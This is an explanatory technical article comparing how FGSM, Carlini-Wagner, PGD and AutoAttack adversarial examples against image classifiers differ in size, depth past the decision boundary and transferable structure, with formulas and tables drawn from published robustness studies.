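The quality of an attack can vary between libraries because they implement it differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. It scored each implementation by how close its perturbations were in size to the smallest found by any attack. An implementation that always matched the smallest would score 100.

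The scores for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on two CIFAR-10 networks were as follows.

| Library | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 96.0 | 94.4 |
| Foolbox | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| CleverHans | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 84.8 | 68.8 |
| TorchAttacks | 65.3 | 84.4 |

If the smallest known perturbations average 0.10, the largest of them is 0.30, and anything above 0.30 counts as 0.30, then a score of 84.8 corresponds to an average of about 0.13 and a score of 65.3 to about 0.17. Under these assumptions, a weaker implementation would inflate the perturbations on an undefended network by 30 to 70 percent, far less than the eightfold gap between this attack and PGD's maximum.

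The toolbox's lower score is partly due to the budget of passes. Cinà and colleagues found that it computes the gradients of the two competing logits separately, which takes two backward passes instead of one, so it completes fewer steps within that budget. It still fooled the undefended network on 99.5 percent of images. This suggests that the failures in the hardness experiment were due more to the 25 iterations than to the library, although the two studies attacked different networks.

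### Fragile examples, and what kappa does to transfer

Examples on the boundary should be easy to undo, most simply by saving them as image files. Ordinary files store 256 levels per pixel value, so saving rounds the continuous values that the attack searches over. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding slightly degraded their adversarial examples, but they could always repair the damage by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They noted that rounding rarely affects the success rate of FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1, the setting in the hardness experiment.

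Rounding moves each value by at most 1/510, which adds up to an L2 norm of about 0.06. That is more than a quarter of a typical Carlini-Wagner perturbation, but its direction is essentially random, so it has little effect on the logits. If the margin's gradient has length 12, rounding typically shifts the margin by only about 0.014. That wouldn't change the label of an example with a margin of 1, but it could easily return one with a margin of 0.01 to its original label, and a search at κ = 0 is meant to end with margins of about that size.

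A change of network has a similar effect, which Carlini and Wagner tested directly. They split a training set of handwritten digits in two, trained a network on each half, and tried adversarial examples made on one network against the other, with κ ranging from 0 to 40. The transfer rate rose linearly until κ reached 20, then levelled off at nearly 100 percent. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, transfer reached 100 percent only at κ = 40.

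A κ of 20 is a large margin, at which the first network assigns the wrong label about 485 million times the probability of the runner-up. The figure is specific to these networks because logits have no common scale, and CIFAR-10 classifiers might need a higher or lower κ. The direction of the effect matters for the hardness degree, which measures transfer to earlier checkpoints. Raising κ makes the perturbation larger and the example transfer better, so it should also make the example settle earlier, whereas the size explanation predicts that it would settle later.

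A shallow example can end up with a high hardness degree because a small change in the network is enough to restore its original label. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate by 4.5 percent each epoch, from 0.1 to 0.001, so the network changed little towards the end. But suppose the lead at a given input still drifts by about 0.5 from one epoch to the next. If the final checkpoint gives the wrong label with a margin of 0.01, the checkpoint before it is almost as likely to give the original label as the wrong one. If it gives the original label, the hardness degree is 99, the highest possible. An example with a margin of 5 would keep its wrong label through that drift. Rerunning the attack against the same checkpoints with κ at 5, 10 and 20 would show whether the degrees fall as the perturbations grow.

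## PGD: many small steps within a fixed limit

At κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack gains nothing by moving an image further once its label has changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) has different priorities. It accepts any perturbation within a fixed limit and spends its whole run trying to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the attacker's task as finding

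max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with an L-infinity norm of at most ε

This formula does not include the predicted label, so even after the classifier mislabels an image, the objective is still to raise the loss as far as possible within the limit.

### The update and the projection

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and corrects the result each time:

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

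The symbol Π stands for the projection, which returns the image to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity limit, this means clipping each pixel value so that it stays within epsilon of its original value and between 0 and 1. For example, with a limit of 8/255, a pixel value that starts at 0.500 may vary between 0.469 and 0.531. Two upward steps of 3/255 bring it to 0.524. A third would bring it to 0.535, so the projection sets it back to 0.531.

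Mądry and colleagues credited the update to Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, whose iterative version of FGSM is essentially the same procedure. Mądry's group added random starting points within the limit and studied where the attack ended up. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points within the limit and nearly at right angles to one another, yet they reached similar losses, with no extreme outliers. The loss that PGD reaches therefore depends little on where it starts. Some of the perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, which is the only gradient that FGSM uses.

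### Fifty steps in the hardness experiment

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran untargeted PGD for 50 steps of 3/255 with a limit of 8/255. A pixel value that moves in the same direction each time reaches the limit on the third step. The remaining 47 steps cannot move it further in that direction, but they can move it back if the gradient changes sign. Moving a value from one end of its allowed range to the other takes six steps, so 47 steps are enough to do this seven times.

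The cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the label changes. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, write it in terms of the logits as

L = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

When one wrong class t is far ahead of all the other classes, the sum is almost equal to exp(z_t), so the loss is almost equal to z_t − z_y. The loss then grows by about one unit for each unit added to the wrong class's lead over the true class, and it has no upper bound.

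In the earlier example, the image's top logit leads by 6 and the gradient has length 12. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, their absolute values sum to about 531, and on a linear network a sign step of 3/255 lowers the true class's lead by 6.2, enough to erase it. With only two classes, the first three steps go as follows.

| Step | Change per pixel value | True class's lead | Cross-entropy loss | Carlini-Wagner penalty at κ = 0 |
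|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 6.0 | 0.002 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 3/255 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/255 | −6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8/255 | −10.6 | 10.6 | 0 |

The predicted label changes on the first step. By the third, the wrong class's logit is 10.6 higher than the true class's, which makes the wrong class about 42,000 times as probable. A Carlini-Wagner search on the same image would leave the two classes almost tied.

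The gradient of the loss also shows why PGD does not slow down:

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

At the start, p_y is about 0.998, so the gradient is tiny. After the label changes, p_y is close to 0 and the gradient is several hundred times larger. Taking the gradient's sign removes this difference, so PGD takes steps of the same size before and after the boundary. It would stall only if p_y were so close to 1 that the computer rounded the gradient to zero. Its 100 percent success rate in the hardness experiment suggests this did not happen.

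The loss does not reliably measure how far an image is past the decision boundary, because it depends only on the true class's probability, while the runner-up may be another wrong class. If an image's logits are 9 for frog, 8 for ship and 1 for the true class, lowering the true class to −5 raises the loss by 6 but leaves the margin between frog and ship at 1. Gao and colleagues compared attacks with different losses on CIFAR-10 and found that twenty steps of PGD with cross-entropy fooled the network 48.3 percent of the time. Targeting the gap between the true class and one wrong class at a time raised this to 51.4 percent. The three-point difference suggests that PGD with cross-entropy usually finds much the same weaknesses, but the success rates do not measure how large the margins were.

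### How much the later steps add

The 47 steps after PGD reaches its limit matter less than one might expect. On both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few iterations. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist PGD, increasing the steps from 7 to 20 reduced accuracy only from 50.0 to 45.8 percent.

The fixed step size can also make the attack loop. Suppose a pixel value is at its upper limit of +8/255 and the gradient there is negative. The next step takes it to +5/255. If the gradient at that point is positive, the following step brings it back to +8/255. Once the whole image returns to an earlier state, the network computes the same gradients as before and the run repeats itself. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stopped runs when they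 detected a cycle. This saved a great deal of computation and gave exactly the same estimate of a network's robustness as the full run.

So most of the depth of a PGD example probably comes from the first few steps, and the later ones make corrections. PGD examples are still much deeper than those from an attack that stops at the boundary. In the case above, PGD would have stopped after one step if it quit as soon as the label changed, with a margin of 0.2 instead of 10.6.

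### Over-optimized examples

Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, call adversarial examples "over-optimized" when an attack keeps optimizing them after the classifier has become fully confident in the wrong label. They made 1,000 adversarial examples against ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, and recorded the highest logit and its probability at each of 100 steps. They used two targeted attacks, iterative FGSM and the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40.

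With both attacks, the probability of the wrong class reached practically 100 percent within a couple of iterations, but its logit kept rising for the rest of the run. In one case, the network classified a picture of an arctic fox correctly with probability 0.99, and three altered copies as "radio" with probability 1.00. The three copies had vastly different logits, but the softmax probabilities did not show the difference.

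Ozbulak and colleagues also compared these logits with those of genuine images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they set a threshold that no genuine image exceeded, then found the adversarial example with the highest logit. On average, the threshold was 68 percent lower than that logit, so the most extreme examples had logits roughly three times as high as any genuine image's. They acknowledged that an attacker who knows about such a threshold can stay below it by capping the logit.

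Depth depends on an attack's settings as well as on the attack itself. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced higher logits than the iterative sign attack on all three datasets, the reverse of what the hardness experiment would suggest. The explanation is κ, which was 40 here and presumably the default of zero in the hardness experiment.

These results only partly apply to the PGD run. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no size limit, and Ozbulak and colleagues did not report the limit for the iterative attack, so the perturbations may have been growing along with the logits. The levelling-off that Mądry and colleagues observed is a better guide to the PGD run, which reaches its limit of 8/255 in three steps. Ozbulak and colleagues also tracked the highest logit rather than the margin, which would grow more slowly if the runner-up's logit rose too.

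### Patterns that belong to the wrong class

Besides depth, the content of the perturbation may explain why PGD's examples are easy. To raise the logit for "cat", the attack has to add patterns that the network responds to as it does to cats. If the network responds this way because those patterns occur in real pictures of cats, the perturbation is more than noise that happens to exploit a flaw.

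In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that this is often the case. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an image. In a two-class problem with labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst small perturbation for each image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Such features can be faint textures that people do not notice, but a network trained only for accuracy will use them if they help.

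Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They took each training image, chose a wrong class for it, and ran targeted PGD until an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. The attack took 100 steps, with an L2 limit of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. They relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks like the original with every label wrong. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

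| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random wrong labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. Random guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 11 percent on Restricted ImageNet if the classes were equally common.

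The version with fixed labels is the more demanding test. Every image of one class received the label of the next class in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content would call a real dog a frog and score close to zero on the correct labels. Instead, the new network gave the correct label 43.7 percent of the time and the shifted label only 16.2 percent of the time. It had learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unmodified photographs.

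A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations using a network trained to resist attacks, which perturbations of that size rarely fool. With fixed wrong labels, the new network's accuracy on the correct labels fell to 5.8 percent, and it gave the shifted label 65.5 percent of the time. It learned from the visible animals and vehicles because it had no effective perturbations to learn from.

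They also trained five network architectures on the set with fixed wrong labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from this set. This fits the idea that an example transfers when two networks have learned the same patterns.

### How general the patterns are

The experiment shows that PGD perturbations can contain useful patterns, but other adversarial examples may not. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that fooled one network but not similar ones, and a new network trained on them could not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They also noted Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy with random wrong labels can come from visible content that leaks into the training signal. This leak cannot explain the result with fixed wrong labels, where learning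 from the visible content would lead to wrong answers.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD examples gave accuracies of 62.0 percent with random wrong labels and 33.4 percent with fixed ones. They then added a term to the attack's loss that kept a group of separately trained networks predicting the original label, and the accuracies fell to 11.3 and 7.8 percent, about the level of guessing. They call these new examples "bugs" because they exploit peculiarities of one trained network.

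To find out how common bugs are among ordinary PGD examples, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how much the copies' average output changed between the original image and the adversarial one, and divided this by the typical difference between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it typically does between, say, a real dog and a real frog, while a score near 0 means it hardly changed. The table gives the percentage of successful examples that scored below 0.10 on an undefended network.

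| PGD limit | Share scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3 |
| 3/255 | 39.6 |
| 5/255 | 14.5 |
| 8/255 | 0.2 |

At 8/255, the limit in the hardness experiment, bugs had almost disappeared. Crawford and colleagues used a targeted attack, 100 steps and a larger network, so the share of bugs might differ for the examples of Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, but only a large difference would matter. Larger perturbations had more effect on other copies of the network, which, like FGSM's transfer rates, fits poorly with the explanation based on size.

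The score measures transfer, so it is an imperfect measure of content. Greater depth also improves transfer, as Carlini and Wagner found when they raised κ, and PGD examples get deeper as the limit increases. Some of the fall from 64.3 to 0.2 percent may therefore be due to depth. The training experiments are better evidence about content, because a new network cannot learn to recognise cats from the attacked network's margin alone.

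Crawford and colleagues also tested how well examples survived random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, with a PGD limit of 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1 percent of the time. Examples built to leave other networks unaffected kept it only 3.9 percent of the time, and 85.7 percent returned to their original label. Before these changes, both kinds had fooled the attacked network almost every time, so success against one network is evidently a poor guide to how stable the wrong label is.

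Ang Li and colleagues raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They argued that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to ordinary classifier training and are of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by reconstructing hidden parts of images. If they are right, Ilyas and colleagues were wrong to treat these features as general properties of the data. But the hardness degree compares checkpoints from a single training run, so a shortcut would affect it in the same way as a general property, provided the network learned the shortcut early and kept using it.

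### Two ways for a wrong label to settle early

An example counts as hard if its hardness degree is above 70, so a PGD example must keep its wrong label from checkpoint 70 onwards to stay out of that group. Depth would help because a large margin can offset changes in the logits. Suppose the wrong class's lead drifts by 0.5 per epoch, as in the earlier illustration. Over 29 epochs, drifts in the same direction would add up to 14.5, enough to overcome a margin of 10.6 and change the label, but independent drifts would add up to only about 2.7. Depth can therefore plausibly explain why so few PGD examples settle late. It less convincingly explains labels that settle in the first few epochs, when the network's parameters were very different and its outputs can't be reliably inferred from a margin measured at the end of training.

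Class-specific patterns in a perturbation would let it fool other checkpoints even with a modest margin. If the network learned by epoch 10 to associate certain patterns with cats, a perturbation containing them would raise the "cat" logit at every later checkpoint, favoring the same wrong class each time. A large margin alone gives less assurance of that, because an earlier checkpoint might rank the wrong classes differently.

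The two explanations overlap, since adding patterns of the wrong class is one way to increase the margin, but an experimenter could partly separate them. Shrinking a finished PGD perturbation until the image is barely past the boundary would remove most of the depth and leave a fainter version of the pattern. Running the attack that does not transfer to other networks until it reached a large margin would give depth without the shared patterns. The explanation based on patterns also depends on when in training a network learns them. Ilyas and colleagues made their perturbations on fully trained networks, so their results do not show whether this happens in the first ten epochs or the last thirty.

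## AutoAttack: a sequence of attacks

PGD can make a weak defence look strong. If its step size is poorly suited to a network, or if the gradient of its loss vanishes, it fails on images for which a successful perturbation exists. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to avoid both problems. AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order with the same limit on perturbation size, and the user sets only that limit.

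In the hardness experiment, AutoAttack had the same limit as PGD, 8/255, and also succeeded every time. Its difficulty profile resembled PGD's, with few examples that settled late, probably because the first of its four attacks, a version of PGD, is enough to fool an undefended classifier.

### APGD and its step size

The first two attacks use Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice epsilon, long enough to take a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At set points in the run, it halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

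- fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last check raised the loss;
- the last check left the step size alone, and the highest loss so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the point with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, it checks whether to halve the step size after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and can shrink to 0.125/255 by step 93. The long early steps explore the allowed region, and the short later ones refine the best point found. The second condition also breaks the loops in which fixed-step PGD can get stuck. Each update includes some of the previous step's movement, which smooths the path.

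These changes improve PGD only modestly. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 defended networks, using cross-entropy loss. The networks' average accuracy was 54.0 percent under APGD and 54.8 percent under the fixed-step version that was most often the strongest of the six.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The first attack in the sequence runs APGD on cross-entropy. The second runs it on the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which is meant for networks where cross-entropy fails because its gradient rounds to zero. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, almost every entry of the gradient rounded to zero, and APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.3 to 79.7 percent. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any predicted label.

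The DLR loss removes the scale by dividing one difference between logits by another. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which for a target class t is

DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

where z_(1), z_(3) and z_(4) are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. On the network with vanishing gradients, this loss brought accuracy down to 41.2 percent. AutoAttack tries up to nine target classes per image, starting with the most probable wrong class.

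The loss also affects how strongly the attack pushes past the decision boundary. Suppose the target class has a logit of 10, the true class 4, and the next two classes 2 and 0. The DLR loss is 6/9, or 0.67. Doubling all four logits doubles the margin from 6 to 12 and raises the cross-entropy from about 6 to about 12, but leaves the DLR loss at 0.67. An attack that maximizes the DLR loss therefore gains nothing from a larger margin that comes only from scaling up the logits. It can still push far past the boundary, because raising the target logit relative to the others also increases the loss.

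### FAB and Square

The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. It approximates the decision boundary by a flat surface, moves the image to that surface, pulls it back toward the original image, and repeats from the new point. AutoAttack counts the final perturbation as a success only if it falls within the size limit.

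Square, the fourth attack, uses no gradients. It changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the classifier's scores move toward a misclassification, and tries again with squares that shrink over the run. It stops when the classifier mislabels the image or after 5,000 queries. Because it needs only the scores, it can succeed on networks whose gradients are useless or misleading.

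Both attacks should therefore produce shallow examples. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested classifiers with a random component, because its examples lie on or very close to the boundary, where a slight variation in the classifier is likely to restore the original label. So FAB examples probably have high hardness degrees, as Carlini-Wagner examples do.

### Which attack produces the examples

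AutoAttack's code first runs the classifier on the original images and sets aside any that the classifier mislabels. Each attack then runs only on the images for which every earlier attack failed. If none remain, the run ends.

In the hardness experiment, ordinary PGD fooled the classifier on every image within the same limit. APGD with cross-entropy is a slightly stronger version of that attack, so it almost certainly left few images, if any, for the other three attacks. The AutoAttack examples were therefore in effect PGD examples made with a different step rule. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did not report how many images each component changed, but the code can print those counts if the attack is repeated.

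The examples should also be about as deep in the wrong class's region as PGD's. APGD completes all 100 steps even if the label changes earlier, and each time the classifier mislabels the current image, the code overwrites the previously saved image with it. APGD therefore returns the last mislabelled image, which is usually close to the highest loss the search could find.

AutoAttack may have had slightly more hard examples than PGD because it returns already mislabelled images unaltered, whereas PGD perturbs every image it receives. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 94.36 percent accurate, so if AutoAttack received the true labels, as is usual, 564 of its 10,000 "adversarial examples" were ordinary photographs that the classifier gets wrong. Such photographs tend to settle late. If half of them had hardness degrees above 70, they would make up 2.8 percent of the profile. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy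 was 76.38 percent, there would be 2,362 unaltered photographs, and the same calculation gives 11.8 percent. Removing them would show whether any hard AutoAttack examples remain.

### What changes on a defended classifier

On a defended classifier, the first attack often fails, leaving images for the later attacks to try. Croce and Hein ran each component separately on the full CIFAR-10 test set. From their results, the table estimates how many of the images returned by the whole sequence would come from each attack, as percentages of all test images, for three defended networks with limits of about 8/255.

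| Source of the returned image | Adversarially trained network | Network on which cross-entropy fails | Network that obscures its gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, already mislabelled | 10.3 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.0 | 4.0 | 39.3 |
| APGD on DLR, at least | 2.2 | 89.5 | 7.7 |
| FAB or Square, at most | 0.01 | 0 | 13.8 |
| Unaltered, every attack failed | 59.5 | 0 | 18.5 |

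On the adversarially trained network, about 70 percent of the images AutoAttack returns are unaltered photographs. Anyone repeating the hardness experiment on such a network would have to remove these first, or the difficulty profile would mostly describe natural images. Nearly all the remaining images come from APGD, but they may settle later than on an undefended network, because even an attack that maximises the loss ends close to the decision boundary when a perturbation of 8/255 is barely enough to change a label.

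In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured each component's contribution by running AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images against four defended networks, adding one component at a time. The first three networks had adversarial training, and the fourth relied on obscuring its gradients. The table gives attack success rates in percent with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Attacks run | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 |
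|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 |
| + APGD on DLR | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 |
| + FAB | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 |
| + Square | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 |

FAB fooled the third network on one additional image and added nothing on the other three. Square added nothing on the first three networks but raised the success rate on the fourth by 11 points. On the first network, adding FAB and Square increased the computation from 1,440 to 6,683 passes per image without fooling the network on any more images. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two APGD attacks on ordinary adversarially trained networks and keeping the full sequence for networks whose gradients may be obscured. Their results cover only four networks and one dataset, but agree with Croce and Hein's larger set of results.

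So even on defended networks, AutoAttack's difficulty profile mostly reflects APGD. Running each component on every image against an undefended classifier, which the code already allows, would be more informative. FAB's perturbations would be small and shallow. Square's would be large, because it changes nearly every pixel value by the full epsilon, but shallow. APGD's would be large and deep. If size makes examples hard, FAB's examples should settle earliest and Square's should behave like APGD's. If shallowness makes them hard, both FAB's and Square's should settle late.

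### How easily a detector finds the perturbations

Lorenz and colleagues tested how well a simple detector could recognise each attack's examples. They used a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the strengths of those patterns. One version of the detector used the images themselves, and another used the attacked network's internal activations. The table gives the percentage of adversarial examples that each version missed on an undefended CIFAR-10 network. DeepFool is another attack that looks for a minimal perturbation.

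| Attack | Missed, using images | Missed, using activations |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoAttack | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.7 | 40.7 |
| DeepFool | 53.3 | 47.0 |

Random guessing would miss about half of the adversarial images. The detector also flagged some natural images as adversarial. If the test set contained equal numbers of each, the reported scores imply that the image version flagged about 8 percent of the natural images when tested on AutoAttack.

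AutoAttack and PGD give nearly the same results here, as expected if both produce PGD examples. But the ranking has little to do with hardness degrees. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner examples both mostly settle late, yet the detector caught every FGSM example and missed many Carlini-Wagner examples.

Perturbation size fits these results better. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller limits for AutoAttack, again on CIFAR-10.

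| AutoAttack's limit | Success rate | Missed, using images |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 100 | 0.3 |
| 2/255 | 94.4 | 10.3 |
| 1/255 | 56.4 | 26.3 |

A limit of 1/255 allows an L2 norm of at most 0.22, close to the estimate of 0.21 for a full Carlini-Wagner attack on a different network. The detector still caught more of the AutoAttack examples at that limit than of the Carlini-Wagner examples, so perturbation size may not explain the whole difference. Detection also improved with resolution. On ImageNet photographs at 8/255, the image version of the detector missed 11 percent of AutoAttack examples when the photographs were reduced to 32 pixels a side, and 0.7 percent at 128 pixels.

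Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even a simple detector would stop almost all of its examples. This objection is reasonable when AutoAttack's success rate is used to forecast real attacks, but weaker when AutoAttack is used to test robustness. A model is robust only if no perturbation within the limit changes the label, whether or not the perturbation is detectable. An attacker who knew about the detector could also search for perturbations that avoid it, which AutoAttack does not do.

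Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. Accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. On the exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of PGD. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of more than 120 models, uses it as the standard test but also accepts results from attacks tailored to a particular defence, so that developers don't design defences merely to withstand AutoAttack.

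Simpler attacks may be enough for general comparisons of classifiers. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored the robustness of 326 ImageNet classifiers with FGSM and PGD in *Beyond Accuracy*, and report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. Running PGD alone is also much faster. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Gao and colleagues found that AutoAttack with targeted components took about 100 times as long as 20 steps of PGD.

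## Size, depth and structure compared across the four attacks

Three explanations could account for the difference in hardness between the attacks. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues suggested the size explanation, that examples with larger perturbations settle later. The depth explanation is that examples settle late when they lie just past the decision boundary. The structural explanation is that examples settle early when their perturbations contain patterns that the network learned early to associate with the wrong class.

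The table compares the four attacks as Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran them. The L2 figures for FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are maximums, and the Carlini-Wagner figure is an estimate for a complete run.

| Attack | L-infinity size | L2 size | When the attack stops | Expected depth | Observed hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.1 | 5.5 | After one step, whatever the label | Large, if the network were linear | Most settle later than PGD's |
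| Carlini-Wagner | No limit | About 0.2 | When its iterations run out, keeping the smallest success | Close to zero, if the search finished | Most settle later than PGD's |
| PGD | 0.031 | 1.74 | After 50 steps, whatever the label | Large | Almost none above 70 |
| AutoAttack | 0.031 | 1.74 | After 100 steps of its first component, for nearly every image | Large | Very few above 70 |

The two attacks whose examples settle late are at opposite ends of the size ranking, so examples do not consistently settle later or earlier as size increases across the four attacks.

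*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) contrasts PGD's goal of maximising a loss with Carlini-Wagner's of finding the smallest successful perturbation. A simple linear classifier shows how much this difference could matter.

### A linear example

Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of 100 inputs, where every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. A positive score gives the right label and a negative score the wrong one. The original image has a score of +0.2.

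A sign step of size ε lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × ε, or 10ε. The step's L2 norm is √100 × ε, also 10ε.

| Perturbation | Attack it resembles | Change per input | L2 norm | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest that works | Carlini-Wagner | 0.02 | 0.2 | Just below 0 |
| Sign step of 0.03 | PGD | 0.03 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sign step of 0.1 | FGSM | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |

All the weights have the same magnitude, so the three perturbations point in the same direction and differ only in length. Any difference in their stability must come from depth or size, not structure.

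Now suppose an earlier checkpoint scores each perturbed image 0.05 higher. The PGD-like example moves to −0.05 and the FGSM-like example to −0.75, so both keep the wrong label. The minimal example moves to about +0.05 and returns to its original label. Depth can therefore explain why Carlini-Wagner examples settle later than PGD's, even though their perturbations are smaller.

But by the same reasoning, FGSM examples should be the easiest of all, because the score would have to rise by 0.8 to restore the original label, eight times as much as for the PGD-like example. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues observed the opposite, so the difficulty of FGSM examples must have some further cause that a linear model leaves out.

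The example can also show how depth and structure interact. An earlier checkpoint may respond to a perturbation less strongly than the final one. Let r be the fraction of the perturbation's effect that carries over to the earlier checkpoint, and suppose that both checkpoints give the original image a score of +0.2. The earlier checkpoint then gives the perturbed image a score of

0.2 − r × (L2 norm of the perturbation)

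The wrong label survives only if r is greater than 0.2 divided by the perturbation's norm. Practically all of the minimal perturbation's effect must carry over, compared with 67 percent for the PGD-like one and 20 percent for the FGSM-like one. If the two checkpoints' weight vectors have the same length, r is the cosine of the angle between them.

In the earlier illustration, PGD took the true class's lead from 6 to −10.6, a fall of 16.6. By the same calculation, the wrong label survives if 36 percent of that effect carries over. A Carlini-Wagner example with a margin of 0.01 on the same image needs 99.8 percent. Deeper examples therefore need less of their effect to carry over, and structure shared between checkpoints increases the fraction that carries over.

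### Size and confidence on a real network

*Feature Squeezing* (2017), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, reports the size of each attack's perturbations and the classifier's confidence in the wrong label. The experiment used 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and an undefended network. The attacks' settings favored high-confidence wrong labels, because a defender could easily reject low-confidence ones.

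The last two columns below give the percentage of images the network labelled correctly, before and after rounding each colour value to one of 16 levels.

| Attack | L-infinity size | L2 size | Mean confidence | Correct before rounding | Correct after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 84.9 | 15 | 21 |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 95.3 | 8 | 29 |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 73.5 | 2 | 72 |
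| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.034 | 0.288 | 97.9 | 0 | 84 |

FGSM's perturbations had more than twice the L2 norm of the iterative version's, yet the network was less confident in the wrong labels. On a linear classifier, the larger sign step would have produced greater confidence. This is some evidence that FGSM examples can be shallower than PGD's on a real network. It is not conclusive, because FGSM's step here was 0.016, and Goodfellow and colleagues found a mean confidence of 96.6 percent with a step of 0.1 on a different network.

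The Carlini-Wagner examples had the highest confidence, though their perturbations had a third of the L2 norm of FGSM's. This is another sign that depth depends on an attack's settings as well as on which attack is used.

However, confidence did not make the Carlini-Wagner examples stable under rounding. The network labelled 84 percent of them correctly after rounding, compared with 21 percent of the FGSM examples, and it had already labelled most of that 21 percent correctly before rounding. Rounding can erase much of a small perturbation, so a large one has an advantage. This is little direct evidence about the hardness degree, which depends on changes to the network rather than to the image. But larger perturbations again produced more stable wrong labels, contrary to what one might expect from the size explanation.

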